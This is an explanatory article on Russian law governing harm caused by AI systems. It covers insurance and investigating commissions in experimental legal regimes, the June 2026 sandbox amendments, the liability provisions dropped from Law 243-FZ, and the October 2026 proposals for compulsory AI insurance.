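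Another explanation is that much of the testing may not involve AI. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control can fall on a parked car without an AI-based solution causing the damage. More than half of the sandboxes are for unmanned aircraft, so the commission rules may cover considerably less of the testing than the insurance rules do.

Suspensions should be the easiest of these events to trace, at least if the subject challenges them in court, because the commercial courts put their cases in a public database. Insurance payouts are harder to trace because an insurer that pays promptly has no reason to announce it, so most visible claims will be disputed ones. A yearly report on the number of accidents, commissions and suspensions, including zeros, would take little effort and remove most of this uncertainty.

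The one finished sandbox tested "personal medical assistants". The government judged it a success and decided to change the ordinary rules so that patients can have their health monitored remotely. Sandboxes are meant to lead to changes like this, but the special protection ends when the activity moves into ordinary law. No programme then requires the operator to insure, and no regulator has to form a commission, unless the new rules include similar duties.

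### Sandboxes where no rules exist yet

Until June 2026, the law allowed a sandbox only if an existing rule stood in the innovation's way (a "legal barrier"), so a company whose technology no rule addressed could not get one. According to the bill's explanatory note, as reported by RAPSI, this requirement had blocked two planned sandboxes, one for unmanned ground vehicles at airports and one for exchanging industrial data.

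Three senators, Andrei Yatskin, Andrei Klishas and Artem Sheikin, drafted bill No. 1158700-8 to remove the condition. According to Sostav's *Госдума приняла закон, упрощающий запуск экспериментов с ИИ* (2026), the bill was introduced in February and passed its first reading in April, and the Duma held the second and third readings together on 10 June. The Federation Council approved it on 17 June. RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон о внедрении экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026) reports that the president signed it on 26 June and that it took effect on official publication the same day. RIA Novosti does not give the act's number, so the bill number is the safest way to identify it.

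The government can now set up a sandbox where no general regulation exists. A sandbox's programme can also impose requirements that are absent from ordinary law or differ from it. The maximum term rises from three years to five. The Federation Council's *Одобрен закон, совершенствующий механизмы применения экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026) adds that one purpose of a sandbox is now to develop general regulation from its results.

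Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's economic policy committee, defended the longer term by saying it allows a fuller test of safety and avoids the work of repeated extensions. Almost every programme that came up for renewal was extended, which supports his second point. But renewal is also when the government has to review the results and decide whether the test should continue, and a five-year term may delay that decision by two years. The 2024 act already allowed extensions of up to three years. If those can follow a full five-year term, a sandbox could last eight years, up from six.

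RAPSI, RIA Novosti and the Federation Council mention no change to insurance or commissions, so the 2024 rules most likely still stand. News summaries can easily omit a small amendment, however, and only the act's text could confirm this.

Even if the wording is the same, the programme has to cover more under the June amendments. In an ordinary transport sandbox, most traffic law still applies around the exemptions, but in a field with no rules of its own, the programme may contain almost all the specific safety requirements as well as the insurance terms. If an unmanned baggage tractor drove into a parked aircraft, the damage could be many times the 10 million roubles per vehicle that the draft programme for driverless transport required, so using the same figure for airports would be a mistake.

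The new power to impose requirements could also help victims, because it gives programmes a clearer basis for making operators report accidents and keep recordings.

Another change lets a subject ask to give up its status. Sheikin (2026), in *Совет Федерации одобрил закон, который упростит тестирование новых технологий*, presents this as making sandboxes more flexible for companies. It could also let an operator leave soon after an accident, before the ministry can suspend it. The operator would still owe compensation, and the regulator should still have to form a commission because the harm happened while the sandbox was running. But the ministry would lose its main way to press the operator to cooperate. If the act allows it, the ministry could sensibly put off such requests until the commission has finished.

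### AI harm outside a sandbox

Outside a sandbox, the Civil Code's ordinary liability rules apply without the additions of the sandbox law (Law 258-FZ). If a cleaning robot in a shopping centre breaks a visitor's ankle, the visitor may have a claim, possibly without having to prove fault, but the robot's owner has no general duty to insure against such claims. No regulator has to investigate, so the visitor must pay for an expert or persuade a court to order an examination. The visitor also cannot rely on the sandbox law's rule that acting lawfully is no defence.

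Other statutes require insurance in particular cases. A car needs ordinary motor insurance whether a person or AI drives it, and the operator of a hazardous plant must have insurance even if AI controls the machinery. These duties depend on how dangerous the object is and were not written for software, so they usually don't apply to a diagnostic program or a hiring tool.

In March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules that would have regulated AI of every kind and included provisions on liability for harm from its use. The law parliament eventually passed, No. 243-FZ on supporting the development of AI, has no liability provisions.

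The scope also shrank, as Law 243-FZ covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs that other software can build on. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a model must, among other things, perform intellectual tasks at a human level or better, serve many different purposes and contain at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Their examples are Yandex's YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

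Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the law excludes specialised systems, traditional machine learning and computer vision. It therefore will not normally apply to the vision software of a delivery robot or a driverless taxi. Even if parliament had kept the liability provisions and applied them to the narrower group of models the law does cover, they would not have covered most of the machines that can physically injure someone.

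The law mainly offers state support to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, which Russian companies must build and run on servers in Russia. These developers also have a few duties that could matter after an accident. They must take security measures, set rules for operating the model, and keep technical documentation of its main parameters and limitations. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot built on such a model could ask a court to order the developer to produce the documentation. If it contained a warning against medical use that the clinic ignored, the patient would have a much stronger case against the clinic.

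The Duma passed the bill on 8 July 2026. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the official portal published the signed law on 26 July. Its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The provisions on labelling AI content and on some government powers take effect on 1 March 2027. Some existing systems have until September 2032 to comply with restrictions on which models they may use.

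### Why parliament left liability out

Denuo attributes the omission to objections from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of legal experts that reviews bills on private law. The council said that parts of the original draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters then removed the provisions on liability and on copyright in AI-generated works.

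Such a contradiction could arise if a separate AI law required fault where the Code does not. Суханов criticised one draft AI law for basing liability on fault. Under such a law, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car could have a weaker claim than one hit by an ordinary car, or a court would have to decide which law prevailed. A draft that only repeated the Code would avoid the conflict but add little.

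Business opposition probably mattered too. ДРТ, a Russian consultancy, reports in *Новости законодательства* (2026) that companies did not support the ministry's earlier draft, and that the focus then moved from strictly regulating all AI to supporting Russian foundation models. Liability provisions would have fitted poorly into a law now meant to support developers. Both explanations can be true, since the council's objections gave the drafters a legal reason to drop provisions that industry already disliked.

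According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, the drafters left responsibility for what neural networks produce to future subordinate acts. Those acts cannot impose liability without fault or require people to insure their liability to others, because the Civil Code reserves both for statutes. A government resolution could require record-keeping or testing, which would help victims prove their claims, but parliament would still have to decide the most important questions.

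### The October draft and compulsory insurance

In October 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, a group of experts published a draft law "On the safe use of artificial intelligence systems", which Бобров (2026) describes in *Закон для нейросети* for the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The draft would add requirements for the makers and operators of AI systems and set out who is liable for errors. It also proposes a register of trusted AI systems, a right to refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases, and human review of significant decisions.

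The draft has no official standing yet. The Ministry of Digital Development was meanwhile preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details of Law 243-FZ, and these were much more likely to be adopted than the draft.

Garant's *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ* (2026) reports a separate proposal, raised at a conference in Kazan on 31 October, to require owners of AI systems to carry insurance. The word "owner" would need to be defined carefully, because the copyright holder, the firm that adapts the software and the clinic that uses it may all be different.

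Law 169-FZ leaves the insured sum to each sandbox's programme. A law for the whole economy could not do this, so parliament would need to set a scale of sums for different uses. It would also have to deal with the shortage of suitable insurance policies, because requiring cover that nobody sells amounts to banning the activity.

### Should the sandbox rules cover the whole economy?

The argument for extending the sandbox rules is that victims suffer the same harm outside a sandbox. A pedestrian whose leg is broken by a robot has the same medical bills whether or not the robot belonged to a sandbox, and may not know which it was. The October 2026 proposals are partly in line with this argument, since the expert draft would allocate liability generally and the speakers in Kazan wanted compulsory insurance. As reported, neither proposal includes commissions like those in the sandboxes.

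The case for requiring insurance inside sandboxes but not outside them has been much weaker since June 2026, when the government gained the power to open sandboxes in fields with no general rules. The case was good before then, because companies outside had to follow all the ordinary safety rules, which gave the public the protection that a sandbox removes. In a field with no general rules, a company outside the sandbox may face neither safety rules designed for its technology nor a duty to insure. If nothing forbids what it wants to do, it can avoid both insurance and investigation by not applying to join a sandbox. Some companies will still want to join for the legal certainty, or because an airport will not let them in otherwise.

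Topilin and Sheikin favour a more gradual route, in which more fields get sandboxes and lawmakers use the results to shape general law. They argue for it as a way to test technology and adapt legislation. It could also work quite well for insurance, because insurers could learn from a few years of claims what driverless vehicles cost to cover. Someone would have to collect and publish those claims.

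The industry figures Бобров interviewed discussed AI regulation in general, but several of their objections apply here. Valentin Malykh, who runs the language model centre at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, says that advanced models now come out every week, while a bill took about half a year to pass through the last Duma. He compares AI to the internal combustion engine, which changed many industries at once, and thinks that quickly adapting the laws for all of them is practically impossible. Roman Kazykhanov of the marketing group Kokoc doubts that lawmakers can foresee the risks.

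These are strong objections to detailed technical rules, which may be out of date by the time they take effect, but weaker objections to compulsory insurance. Who pays for a broken leg need not depend on which version of a model was running, and liability insurance exists largely because people cannot foresee every accident. The engine comparison arguably supports compulsory insurance, since countries that could not predict how cars would develop still required car owners to have it.

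Sergei Karpovich of the IT company T1 wants the law to set out principles and allocate responsibility, with technical requirements left to secondary rules that are easier to update. He opposes requiring official approval for every model update because it would be expensive and would not guarantee against errors. The sandbox rules on insurance and commissions do not themselves require such approval, so both could fit his approach.

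Cost is the more serious problem. The mobile operator MegaFon wants rules that do not slow innovation. Бобров warns that regulation may strengthen the biggest firms, because they can afford assessments and legal support that small developers cannot. Compulsory insurance would have this effect if premiums were high. But small firms are also the least able to pay a victim themselves, so exempting them would remove the cover where it is most useful.

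Denis Astafyev, founder of the fintech platform SharesPro, suggests limiting the cost by regulating uses of AI according to their risk. He would require monitoring, records of failures and repeat checks after major changes in fields such as medicine, but not for a program that makes greeting cards. He also argues that the developer should not automatically take the blame, because an error can arise when another company adapts the model or when a user acts on its output.

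Commissions would need some such limit. With a few hundred subjects, a regulator can reasonably investigate every case of harm, however small. Across the whole economy, the same duty would require official inquiries into even minor damage, such as a table leg scratched by a robot vacuum cleaner. A workable version would probably reserve commissions for deaths, serious injuries and large losses. It would probably also start by requiring insurance for machines that move among the public, where harm is easiest to recognise and insurers have the most experience.
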